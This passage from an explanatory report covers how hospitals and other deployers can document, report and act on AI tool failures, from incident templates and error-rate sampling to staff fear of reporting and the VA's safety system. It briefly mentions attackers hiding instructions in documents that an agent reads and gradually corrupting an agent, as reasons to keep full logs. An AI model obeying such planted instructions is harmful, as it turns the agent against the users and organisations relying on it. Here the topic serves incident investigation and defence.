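Sidhu and colleagues' template is one of several proposals for what a report to an outside body should include. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for the OECD, seven of them mandatory. Dixon and Frase list components that regulators could use to build their own forms.

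| Field | Sidhu and colleagues | Perset and colleagues | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Mandatory: start, detection and end, each of which may be "unknown" | Optional: first known occurrence | Start and end |
| System and version | Mandatory | Optional | Through the developer's published documentation |
| Cause | Mandatory, but "unknown" is an option | Mandatory: how the system relates to the incident | Technical factors, separate from human and other factors |
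| Harm | Mandatory: type, and who or what it affected | Mandatory: type and severity | Type, severity, frequency and whether anyone can put it right |
| Near miss | No separate option | Comes under "hazard" | A separate type of event |
| Safeguards in place | Optional | No separate field | Included |
| Supporting material | No separate field | Mandatory | No separate field |
| Steps to reproduce | No separate field | Optional | No separate field |

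Someone could complete all seven of the OECD's mandatory fields without saying when the failure happened or which product failed. That may be acceptable for tracking trends across countries, the framework's main purpose, but it would give an engineer little to work on. Sidhu and colleagues' template is better for finding a cause, and it lets people mark dates and numbers as "known", "estimated" or "unknown". But it requires the model's name and version, and a nurse may know only the vendor's name. A hospital that adapts the template should let nurses leave those fields for IT staff to fill in.

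None of the three has a separate field for what the system should have done. An internal form needs one because the engineer reading it will not know the patient.

The nurse's first record could be this short:

- What the tool did: at 10:40 on 3 March, the draft note for case 4471 included "allergic to penicillin".
- What it should have done: recorded no allergy. The medication chart shows that he took penicillin on 5 February without a reaction.
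- Harm: none. I deleted the line before a doctor prescribed anything. I noticed only because I gave him the February dose.
- Seen before: not by me. I have not asked others yet.
- Product and version: the name on the login screen; version unknown.
- Cause: unknown.
- Evidence: the draft is in the tool's history. I have asked IT to keep it and the recording.

### Extra evidence for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or an email account. Its final answer may not show which step failed. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that normally looks up a person's orders before advising them. If the order system refuses the lookup because of a limit on the number of requests, the agent gives generic advice instead. The customer sees only the poor advice, but the refused request is recorded in the log.

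They recommend that a report on an agent include the exact version of the model and system, the tools the agent had, what each tool allowed it to do, and a log with sensitive details removed. The developer and deployer should keep the full log in case an investigator needs it, including every input and output, each tool's replies and errors, and the state of the tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping basket. They should also keep the reasoning the agent wrote down as it worked, although this does not always match how the model reached its answer.

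*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident needs, for example when an attacker hides instructions in a document that an agent reads. Much of the list would also help with reports of ordinary mistakes. It includes the tools the agent could use and those it did use, with the exact requests and responses. It also includes whose account and permissions the agent had, who or what gave it the task, and what it read from and wrote to its memory.

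They also distinguish between an agent's independence by design and in practice. A hospital's policy may say that a clerk approves each appointment cancellation, while the clerk actually approves fifty at a time with one click.

Suppose an AI booking agent cancels the wrong patient's operation. IT staff can retrieve the agent's requests to the booking system, but the clerk should write down what she asked for and what the screen showed when she approved the agent's action. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a log may record a click on part of a page without recording what the button meant. Their list of fields is preliminary, and they leave open which should be mandatory. For a first report, the clerk's account and a request to preserve the logs are enough.

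### Checking a vendor's error rate

Staff who doubt a vendor's claim about how often its product fails can check a random sample of its output. Suppose the vendor says that 1% of its draft notes contain a major error. A clinic checks 200 randomly chosen drafts and finds six with major errors, when it should expect about two at a rate of 1%.

Six could still be bad luck. To see how bad, the clinic can assume that the claim is true and calculate how often a random 200 drafts would contain six or more major errors. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution:

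P(6 or more) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 5

The chances of finding 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 errors are about 13.4%, 27.1%, 27.2%, 18.1%, 9.0% and 3.6%. These add up to 98.4%, so the chance of finding six or more is about 1.6%. The spreadsheet formula for that last figure is =1-BINOM.DIST(5,200,0.01,TRUE).

So a product that met the claim would do this badly in about one check in 60 (1.6%), which is good reason to doubt the claim and ask the vendor for its data. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how believable it was beforehand, so it is not simply 1.6%. The true error rate may also differ from the 3% observed, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%. Four errors would have been much weaker evidence against the claim, because a product that met it would make four or more in about 14% of checks.

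The calculation works only if every draft had the same chance of selection. Suppose the clinic has 5,000 drafts and the vendor is exactly right, so 50 of them (1%) contain major errors. If staff pick the 200 that looked suspicious, they might find 30 of the 50 and announce an error rate of 15%. Each of those 30 errors deserves a report, but they can't be used to estimate the overall rate. Instead, the clinic should list all the drafts from a period, number them and let a computer choose 200. It should also check all 200, because stopping as soon as the result looks bad would distort the estimate too.

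The clinic has to define a "major error" before it starts, using the vendor's definition if there is one. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, doctors checked 356 of 7,545 drafts. Of the drafts they checked, 5.3% had an error that risked serious harm if uncorrected, and about 32% had at least one fault of any kind. A vendor and a hospital using different definitions could therefore honestly report error rates that differ by a factor of about six for the same drafts.

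In that pilot, the form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, so 200 forms would take about two hours, plus the time to read the notes. The 5.3% figure is a rough estimate because the doctors were volunteers who reviewed their own patients' notes, and most checked fewer than the 20 requested. A second reader with access to the recording would catch errors that a doctor had forgotten or never noticed.

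The clinic should also check where its six errors came from. If they all came from one doctor, the binomial calculation overstates the case against the vendor, because it treats the drafts as independent. A faulty microphone or an unusual template would then be worth checking first. If 20 clinics ran this check on a product that met its claim, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one would find six or more errors. A fresh random sample, or results pooled from several sites, would help show whether the first clinic was just unlucky.

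### Limits on gathering evidence

Staff often have permission to see evidence but not to take it. A draft note contains a patient's health data, and a log may contain data on hundreds of patients. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little personal data as possible and replacing names with codes, but they warn that people have identified individuals from such data. A report that leaves the hospital should normally carry a case number that only the hospital can link to the patient.

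Trade secrets create a similar problem, because the vendor may treat its hidden instructions to the model, its technical documents or the contract terms as confidential. The nurse can describe what the tool did without attaching any of these. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise distinguish what an organisation keeps to reconstruct an incident from what it discloses in a report.

Logs can also be deleted before staff finish checking a failure. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' prompts and its models' answers for 30 days by default. The nurse needed six weeks to find three more false allergies, and by then a 30-day log of the first would have been deleted. Once they apply, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require logs to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even this may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent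 gradually.

Some rules of thumb follow for anyone who gathers evidence at work:

- Write the record on the same day, and label guesses as guesses.
- Copy the exact wording into the official report before correcting an error. Then correct it without delay, since the patient's safety comes first.
- Ask IT or records staff in writing to preserve the draft, the recording and the logs. Give them the time and the case number.
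- Open only the records that your job entitles you to open. The system may log every search, and a search through other patients' files can become a disciplinary case of its own.
- Keep patient data off personal phones, private email and public chatbots, including when you try to reproduce the error.
- Keep the date and reference number of your report, with a summary that identifies no patient.
- Take legal advice before you remove or copy any document without permission. A law that protects the report may not protect the copying.

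## Why staff stay silent and what makes them speak

A nurse who has clearly documented a false allergy entered by an AI tool still has to decide whether to report it. If the report leads to a fix, most of the benefit goes to patients she will never meet. Reporting may take only ten minutes at the end of her shift, but she could also lose her manager's goodwill or even her job.

### What puts people off

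Some staff fear their employer will punish them for reporting. WRITER (2026), a company that sells AI agents, surveyed 1,200 employees who use generative AI at work and 1,200 senior executives in the United States and western Europe. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of the employees had seen an AI tool produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting such behaviour internally because they feared retaliation. Yet 90% of the executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns.

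The employees in WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) were non-technical, so they resemble nurses and loan officers more than engineers who build models. Other executives are less confident about their staff. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Where AI breaks—or breaks through*, 43% of 1,000 executives said that employees did not feel safe raising concerns. That is hard to reconcile with WRITER's 90%, and the difference may come from whom each company asked and how it worded the question. Both companies sell AI products. Their surveys suggest that fear is common, but opinion surveys cannot show how often employers retaliate.

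Staff are more afraid to report an error that they should have caught themselves. If a doctor signs an AI-written note that lists a false allergy and a pharmacist notices a week later, a report about the software also shows that the doctor missed the error. In IBM's *AI Puts Critical Thinking at the Center of Workforce Priorities* (2026), 43% of 8,800 employees said the blame falls on them when something goes wrong with AI.

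In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), the employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe considers discipline appropriate when someone passes on AI output without reviewing it and causes serious damage, but not in the same way when an employee followed the policy, checked the output and still missed a mistake. The distinction is reasonable, but a doctor who signed forty notes in a day may have no way to prove that he read a particular one carefully, so he is safer not reporting an error in it. A nurse who caught the error in time has less to fear. Hospitals will therefore probably receive more reports of errors their staff caught than of errors that reached patients.

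*Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports research in which people were more likely to blame AI "employees" for mistakes at work. This might make failures easier to report, but the research also found that people became sloppier, and people who check less notice fewer failures.

Someone who used an unapproved AI tool has a further reason to keep quiet, because reporting its failure would reveal that they used it. The largest survey of concealed AI use, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), reached over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that almost half of the more than 32,000 workers surveyed admitted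 using AI inappropriately at work. About 57% had hidden their use of AI or had not been open about it, according to HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*.

People may hide their use of AI even when it is permitted because they think colleagues would look down on them. An experiment by the software company Atlassian suggests they are right. In *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 961 American office workers judged identical pieces of writing. When they knew AI had helped, they rated the writer as lazier, less principled and less worthy of recommendation.

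When WRITER's more recent survey asked employees directly about rule-breaking, 16% said they had used AI systems that their employer had explicitly banned, and more than a third said they had put confidential or sensitive company information into public AI tools, HRreview reports. A social worker might paste a client's history into a public chatbot and get back a summary with an invented suicide warning. To report the error, he would have to admit that he had shared the client's data, so he would probably delete the warning and say nothing.

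Other people stay silent because they doubt that a report will change anything. A survey for IBM in September 2026 asked 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Middle East about AI incidents (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Four in five said that one had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. The other 60% may still have repaired the tool or retrained staff, but the person who reported the problem may think nothing changed if nobody tells them.

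Staff may also feel that they have to show enthusiasm for AI. In WRITER's survey, 77% of executives said that employees who refuse to become proficient in AI will miss out on promotions and leadership roles, and 60% planned to lay off people who can't or won't use it. The survey also found that 29% of employees had "sabotaged" their company's AI strategy, but its examples of sabotage include refusing to use AI, so the figure could include a nurse who stopped using a note-taking tool after it recorded four false allergies.

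Junior staff feel this pressure most. *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), by SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, found that 45% of entry-level and early-career workers reported pressure to use AI. The IBM Institute for Business Value found that 81% of executives said their organisations reward staff for building AI skills, while 65% said their organisations reward staff for finding and correcting AI problems.

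Many failures, like the false lines that staff delete from drafts, go unreported because staff don't think of them as something to report. Hospitals had this problem long before AI-drafted notes. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospital administrators said that most of the other events went unreported because staff had not considered them reportable.

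The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 83% of the public also did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. Some may have lived in countries that had none, because many countries were still drafting their rules. But a nurse does not need to know the law to report a wrong note if her hospital has told her it wants such reports.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern. These workers build AI and are not staff at organisations that deploy it. When asked why they kept quiet, 42% said they feared the industry would blacklist them and 40% said they feared losing company shares. Few nurses, for example, have such shares to lose. Movchan published the study on its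 own blog, and the 82% is worth quoting only after checking how many people it surveyed, how it found them and who paid for the study.

### What 30 famous cases can show

Beri and Baker studied people who had overcome such deterrents. They drew their 30 whistleblowers at random from two public lists of notable cases since 1970. One list came from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading published interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields.

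Some figures are ranges because the sources did not settle every point. For example, 17 of the 30 people had suffered retaliation and three more cases were unclear, so the rate is between 57% and 67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
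| Had a moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Feared retaliation beforehand | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Faced social pressure against reporting | 47–77% |
| Reported inside the organisation first | 50% |
| Made their last report to an outside body | At least 83% |

Motives overlapped. For example, someone could want to stop a fraud and also dislike the boss who ran it. The 27% figure for financial motives may understate how strongly money can motivate people to speak up, because only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them.

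The sample cannot show why people stay silent, because everyone in it spoke up. If fear of retaliation had stopped a hundred colleagues for each person who came forward, these figures would look the same. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who kept quiet, but found too little to publish as data.

The sample may also overstate the retaliation rate for ordinary staff who report problems, because a dismissal helps to make a case famous. The sample is small as well. Even for the whistleblowers on those two lists, 17 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%, at 95% confidence.

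None of the cases concerns an organisation that deploys AI. About 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and most cases were American, so their experience is a weak guide to the nurse's.

Other studies support some of these findings. Beri and Baker cite an earlier study, without the bias towards famous cases, which also found that whistleblowers turn to more independent recipients over time. A study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers found that they acted mainly out of integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law entitled them to a share of any money recovered. If staff at deployers are similar, many already want to report, and an employer may gain more by making reporting safer and easier than by paying them.

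### Anonymity in a small team

Anonymity protects people only if the report does not identify them. In her record of the false allergy, the nurse wrote that she noticed it because she had given the patient penicillin on 5 February. Anyone with access to the medication chart can look up who gave that dose. She could leave that sentence out, but it is also the evidence that the hospital relied on luck to catch the error.

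Even without that sentence, her colleagues may recognise her. Perhaps only four nurses worked on the ward that morning, and only one of them had complained about the tool at the last team meeting. The records system may also log who opened the draft. Anonymity works better for a pattern that many people could have seen, such as a rise in false allergies across ten wards after an update.

For a single event in a small team, confidentiality is more realistic than anonymity. One person receives the report, knows who sent it and does not pass on the name. The reporter has to trust that person, but the recipient can ask her questions and tell her what happened next. With a fully anonymous report, the recipient can do neither, unless it comes through a lawyer or a platform that can carry messages both ways.

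Four of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity. All four obtained it, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low partly because anonymous people rarely become famous and partly because stress affects people's decisions. They also note that going public may deter an employer from retaliating, because retaliation is easier to recognise when everyone knows who made the report.

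### Rewards as a share of penalties

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI. They cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, and note that the SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. They suggest a higher percentage for AI unless the penalties are very large, because people who report may give up lucrative careers.

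Critics worry that rewards attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little damage if the office that receives them can reliably reject them. This requires enough staff, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people for the job. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Money may also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, though experiments on this have produced conflicting results. The reward has to be smaller than the penalty, or an employee and employer could agree to break the law, collect the reward and share the profit.

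Rewards of this kind suit an employee who exposes deliberate lawbreaking. If a bank paid a $20 million penalty for concealing an illegal credit model, a reward of 10 to 30% would be $2 million to $6 million. But a nurse who reports a false allergy would receive nothing, even if her report prevented a death, because the error leads to no penalty. Most failures that staff at deployers see are probably closer to the nurse's case than to the bank's.

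Awards set as a percentage of the penalty also pay more for a late report of a disaster than for an early report of a small fault. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably, which weakens the incentive to wait, but reporting a near miss still earns nothing.

An employer can reward staff for catching an AI problem without waiting for a penalty. Among the IBM Institute for Business Value's "top performers", 79% reward employees who raise and correct AI problems. This does not show that the rewards improved performance, but thanking someone in front of colleagues takes little effort and counters the impression that managers only want good news about AI.

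### A duty to report

If a hospital requires staff to log false clinical facts in the AI's output, a nurse who logs one is doing her job, and her manager will find it harder to call her disloyal or hostile to AI. If the requirement comes with examples, staff also learn what to report.

But the duty can make fear of blame worse. Suppose a doctor realises in May that he signed a false note in March and should have noticed at the time. Under a strict duty he has broken two rules, so he has more to hide. The hospital could reduce this problem by starting the deadline on the day he realises and accepting late reports without a penalty.

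A duty to report also needs to be narrow. In the University of California, Davis, pilot, about a third of the drafts that doctors checked had some fault, and staff would soon ignore a duty to fill in a form for each one. A duty limited to false allergies, drugs, diagnoses and warnings would be easier to follow.

A duty cannot make people report problems they do not recognise. American hospitals had to track harmful events to take part in Medicare, yet the inspector general found that their systems missed most of these events.

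### How aviation protects people who report

Non-punitive reporting means that an organisation does not discipline people for the honest mistakes or hazards they report. Aviation has practised it for half a century. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to other airlines.

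The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no such power, began to run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works in four steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, with their name on a separate strip.
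2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the person with questions.
3. They stamp the strip with the date and return it as a receipt, without keeping the name.
4. They remove other identifying details, add the report to a database and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

This confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using any other report to punish the person who sent it.

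The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from radar. The pilot can then produce the receipt. The FAA can record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
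- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, because sending the form in time may save their licence. But the immunity binds the FAA, not the pilot's employer.

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, covers employers too. Aviation organisations may not penalise staff or contractors for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or extreme disregard of an obvious risk. Each organisation must write internal rules on this after consulting staff representatives, and workers can complain to a national body if their employer breaks these rules. The United Kingdom kept a version of the regulation after it left the EU.

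The regulation protects staff who report and also requires some of them to do so. Pilots, engineers, controllers and staff in other listed roles must report specified kinds of event within 72 hours, and can report anything else voluntarily. The organisation then has 72 hours to tell the authority. If its analysis finds a safety risk, it must send preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and should normally send final results within three months. Where appropriate, it must also regularly tell staff what it did in response, which addresses the doubt that reports change anything.

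Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from reporting.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it is the body that would punish them. A recruiter or loan officer usually has no comparable licence to lose and is more likely to fear their own manager, so a regulator's promise not to fine them would do little to reassure them. The European rule is a better model because it restricts employers. An employer can also adopt the same rule without waiting for a law.

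Aviation's protection for people who report also suits unapproved AI tools badly. The FAA's immunity covers only inadvertent violations, and the EU regulation lets employers punish wilful misconduct. The social worker who pasted a client's history into a banned chatbot acted deliberately, so copying either scheme might leave him unprotected. An employer that wants to hear about such failures would have to go further than aviation does, for example by promising not to discipline anyone for using an unapproved tool if they report its failure promptly. Some staff might then take the ban less seriously. Limiting each person to one amnesty and excluding anyone who shares data for personal gain would reduce that risk.

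Pilots can also recognise many of their errors more easily. A pilot told to fly at 10,000 feet can see from the altimeter that the plane is at 10,600. Doctors have no similar instrument to show that a sentence in a clinical note is false, so a doctor who believes the sentence will not report it, even with immunity.

Aircraft also change more slowly than AI products. A report about a type of aircraft may stay useful for years, while a vendor can replace the model behind a note-taking tool overnight without changing the tool's name. A nurse who waits until she feels safe reporting a failure may be describing a version that no longer exists.

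There is little evidence from organisations that deploy AI. In an IBM survey, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI where the head of human resources held or shared responsibility for which decisions stay with people, compared with 43% where human resources only advised. Organisations that give human resources this role may also treat their staff better in other ways, so the survey does not show that the role itself makes people feel safe. A hospital could learn more by introducing a non-punitive rule on some wards before others and comparing, for each group of wards, the number of false allergies staff report with the number found in a random check of notes.

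## Running a reporting channel inside the deployer

A nurse may report a false allergy and still achieve nothing if her report goes into a system that cannot separate AI failures from other mistakes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had such a system. The department's inspector general, an independent watchdog, described the problem in two reports in 2026.

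### No mention of AI in the VA's safety reports

The VA gives staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patients' information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in text from a patient's record or a transcript of an appointment, adds an instruction, and can copy the answer into the record. The VA Office of Inspector General began reviewing this practice in October 2025 and published a warning on 15 January 2026, before finishing the review. The warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concluded that the VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools.

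The VA Office of Inspector General published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, on 11 June 2026. VA staff record medical errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which the department shares with the military's health agency. The system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none.

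Staff were using the tools. Over 90 days, almost 11,000 people were active on an internal discussion site for VA GPT. The inspectors found 135 prompts in an app for sharing them, of which 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes. The VA has no means of measuring how many notes staff wrote this way. If any of the 1,303 posts and replies on the discussion site described an error, it did not reach the safety system as an AI problem.

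The inspectors traced this to several causes. One was that the reporting form's drop-down list of causes had no entry for AI. In 2025 the VA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked the military's health agency to add one, but the agencies had not reached a decision. Without that entry, a patient safety manager may file a report by what happened to the patient, so a false allergy that led to a poor choice of antibiotic would be recorded as a medication error. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

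The records did not label AI-written text, so an investigator who found an error in a note could not tell whether a doctor or a chat tool had written that sentence. She also could not retrieve other notes from the same tool to look for a pattern.

VA leaders also compared the chat tools to search engines and held users responsible for checking the results. The inspectors called the comparison flawed, because a chat tool composes new text instead of finding existing pages. Unlike a bad search result, a bad draft can enter the medical record, where the next doctor may take it as fact. The department had classed Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, as "high-impact", which under federal rules meant it needed testing before use, continued monitoring and feedback from users. The chat tools had no such requirements, although most of the clinical prompts that staff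 shared were for similar work.

The patient safety centre could have pointed this out, but the two small teams in charge of AI did not involve it when they offered the tools for clinical work. The centre's AI lead reported one meeting with the VA's digital health office and several attempts at contact, none of which led to joint work.

The VA's leaders had a reason for their approach. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office told agencies to remove needless bureaucracy around AI, and one leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". One of the two AI teams had only three staff, who could hardly have vetted every prompt. But the same memorandum required safeguards proportionate to the risk, and a clinician at the lowest level sees only her own patients.

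After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions (*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*). That safeguard depends on staff catching the AI's errors, which they don't always do. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who studies safety at the American hospital group MedStar Health, described simulations in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it.

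### Why zero reports does not mean zero failures

An AI tool's error leads to a report that mentions AI only if someone notices the error and decides to report it, and the report names AI as a possible cause. The number of such reports is roughly the number of errors multiplied by the share that are noticed, the share of those that are reported, and the share of those reports that name AI.

AI-drafted notes could introduce 1,000 major errors into a hospital's records in a year without any staff report mentioning AI. As an invented example, suppose clinicians put 100,000 AI-drafted notes into records in a year and 1% contain a major error. If staff notice half of these 1,000 errors and report a tenth of the ones they notice, the hospital receives 50 reports. If each report has a 1 in 50 chance of mentioning AI, the chance that none does is about 36% (0.98⁵⁰). With a better form that identified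 AI in half the reports, the hospital would expect 25 reports that identify it.

There is evidence of losses at each step. Fierce Healthcare's *Our patients deserve better safety reporting. AI could be the answer*, an opinion piece, cites a federal study that found American hospitals miss about half the events that harm patients. In a survey by ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, 31% of 124 respondents had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small to give a national rate, but most respondents were quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders, so the share who were unsure is worrying.

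The VA's result does not prove that its chat tools often fail either. It also depends on the search terms, since a nurse might write "Copilot" without using the word AI. Checking a random sample of notes would be a better way to find out how often the tools fail than searching reports, but the VA would first have to know which notes AI had helped to write.

### What the VA agreed to change

The inspector general made three recommendations to the head of the VA's health service:

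- Define which clinical uses of chat tools are acceptable, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
- Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should also apply to chat tools.
- Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

The department agreed "in principle" with the first and fully with the other two, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. After the January warning, the VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety centre a place on the committee that assesses AI. The centre plans to add an AI category to the reporting system in its next update and to run a campaign to teach staff what to report.

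The VA promises guidance with "penalties for inappropriate use", which may discourage staff from reporting errors unless it also adopts a rule against punishing people who report promptly. The recommendations do not expressly call for a label on AI-written text, though the "transparency mechanisms" mentioned in the VA's reply could include one. Without a label, the new category will work only when the person reporting already suspects that AI wrote the text.

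### An existing system or a new one

Most hospitals should add AI to their existing safety reporting system. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes how Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, does this. Its ordinary safety form has a flag for AI, so a nurse reports a false allergy in the same place as a fall or a wrong dose. With a separate AI form, she would have to work out whether AI was involved before she knew where to report. A separate form would also make reporting more complex, and ECRI names overly complex reporting systems as one cause of under-reporting, according to TechTarget (2026).

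A flag alone will miss many AI problems. MedStar has a similar option on its form, and Ratwani calls it "a weak solution", because staff often attribute an AI problem to something else. A hospital can also offer "not sure" as an answer on the form, and its IT staff can compare all safety reports with the logs of AI tools to find patients whose records a tool had read or changed. This comparison requires a list of the hospital's AI tools. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, its purpose and the person accountable for it.

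Duke has a separate inbox where staff can report problems that are not safety events, such as a tool that is awkward to use or seems unfair to some patients. The AI governance team reads it. Joyce and colleagues also suggest a thumbs-down button beside the output. Pressing it takes a second, and a sudden rise in presses after an update would be a useful warning, though a press does not show what was wrong.

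A bank or recruitment firm may have no safety system, but it could take reports of AI failures through its register of operational risks or its complaints process. The IT help desk is less suitable, even though staff already know it, because help desks usually close a ticket once the user can work again. If a loan officer re-enters an application and gets a sensible score, the help desk may close the ticket while the previous applicant's faulty score remains uncorrected.

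### Names, triage and the power to suspend

Confidentiality is the best default for routine reports, because anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. The deployer should also accept anonymous reports, for staff whose complaint concerns their own manager. EU law requires many employers to run an internal channel for whistleblowers, and a deployer can connect it to the channel for AI failures so that a report sent to the wrong one still reaches the right person.

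At Duke, a clinician who understands AI and a monitor from the AI governance team join the normal safety review of a flagged report. They work with the tool's clinical and technical owners, who are accountable for it. The clinician records how severe the event was, its root cause, what the hospital did and what harm could have followed, even if none did. A tool from an outside vendor still needs a technical owner inside the hospital, and some hospitals appoint someone from IT.

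Joyce and colleagues advise keeping the people who oversee a tool separate from those who deploy it, as far as possible. A manager who argued for buying a note-taking tool will find it hard to judge fairly a complaint that it invents allergies. People reviewing reports should also consider how far an error could spread, because software can repeat one mistake across many patients. A false allergy that a nurse deleted looks trivial on an ordinary severity scale, but if an update caused it, the same error may be entering notes on ten wards.

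In that case someone needs the authority to turn the tool off. Joyce and colleagues recommend that a hospital decide before deployment what level of errors would trigger a pause, who is accountable for the decision and how staff will work without the tool. A hospital could divide the authority like this:

- Any member of staff may stop using the tool for a patient in front of them.
- The senior nurse on duty may pause it on the ward.
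- A named clinician, on call at all hours, may suspend it across the hospital without first consulting the vendor or the managers who bought it.
- Restarting it takes the agreement of that clinician and a reviewer from outside the team that runs it.

Suspending an AI tool can also harm patients. Doctors who return to typing notes have less time for them, and turning off a tool that warns of sepsis may be more dangerous than tolerating its false alarms. A partial suspension is often better. For example, the hospital might stop the note-taking tool from writing anything about allergies but keep using it for everything else while the vendor investigates.

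Someone who reports a failure should hear back at several points. If a nurse reports a problem with a hospital's AI tool, she can get an automatic receipt with a reference number at once. Within about three working days, a person should tell her who has her report and whether the tool is still in use. Within a month, she should learn the decision, with reasons if the hospital changes nothing, and the name of someone outside the team that handled her report to whom she can appeal. These deadlines are suggestions, and a small clinic may need longer, but it should publish the deadlines it chooses.

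### Blinded reporting between hospitals

One hospital may see a rare error only once. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a network of health systems and technology companies, addressed this problem in their September 2025 guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The fifth of its seven elements of responsible use is "voluntary, blinded reporting" of safety events that involve AI.

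Here "blinded" means that the reports hide the hospital and the patient from outsiders. It does not mean that the nurse is anonymous to her employer. The guidance sets out roughly these steps:

1. The hospital records the event in its own incident system, as it would any other safety event.
2. It removes the details that identify patients.
3. It sends the report in confidence to an independent body, such as a Patient Safety Organization, a type of body that the US government lists for this purpose.
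4. That body looks for patterns across hospitals and shares what it learns without naming them.

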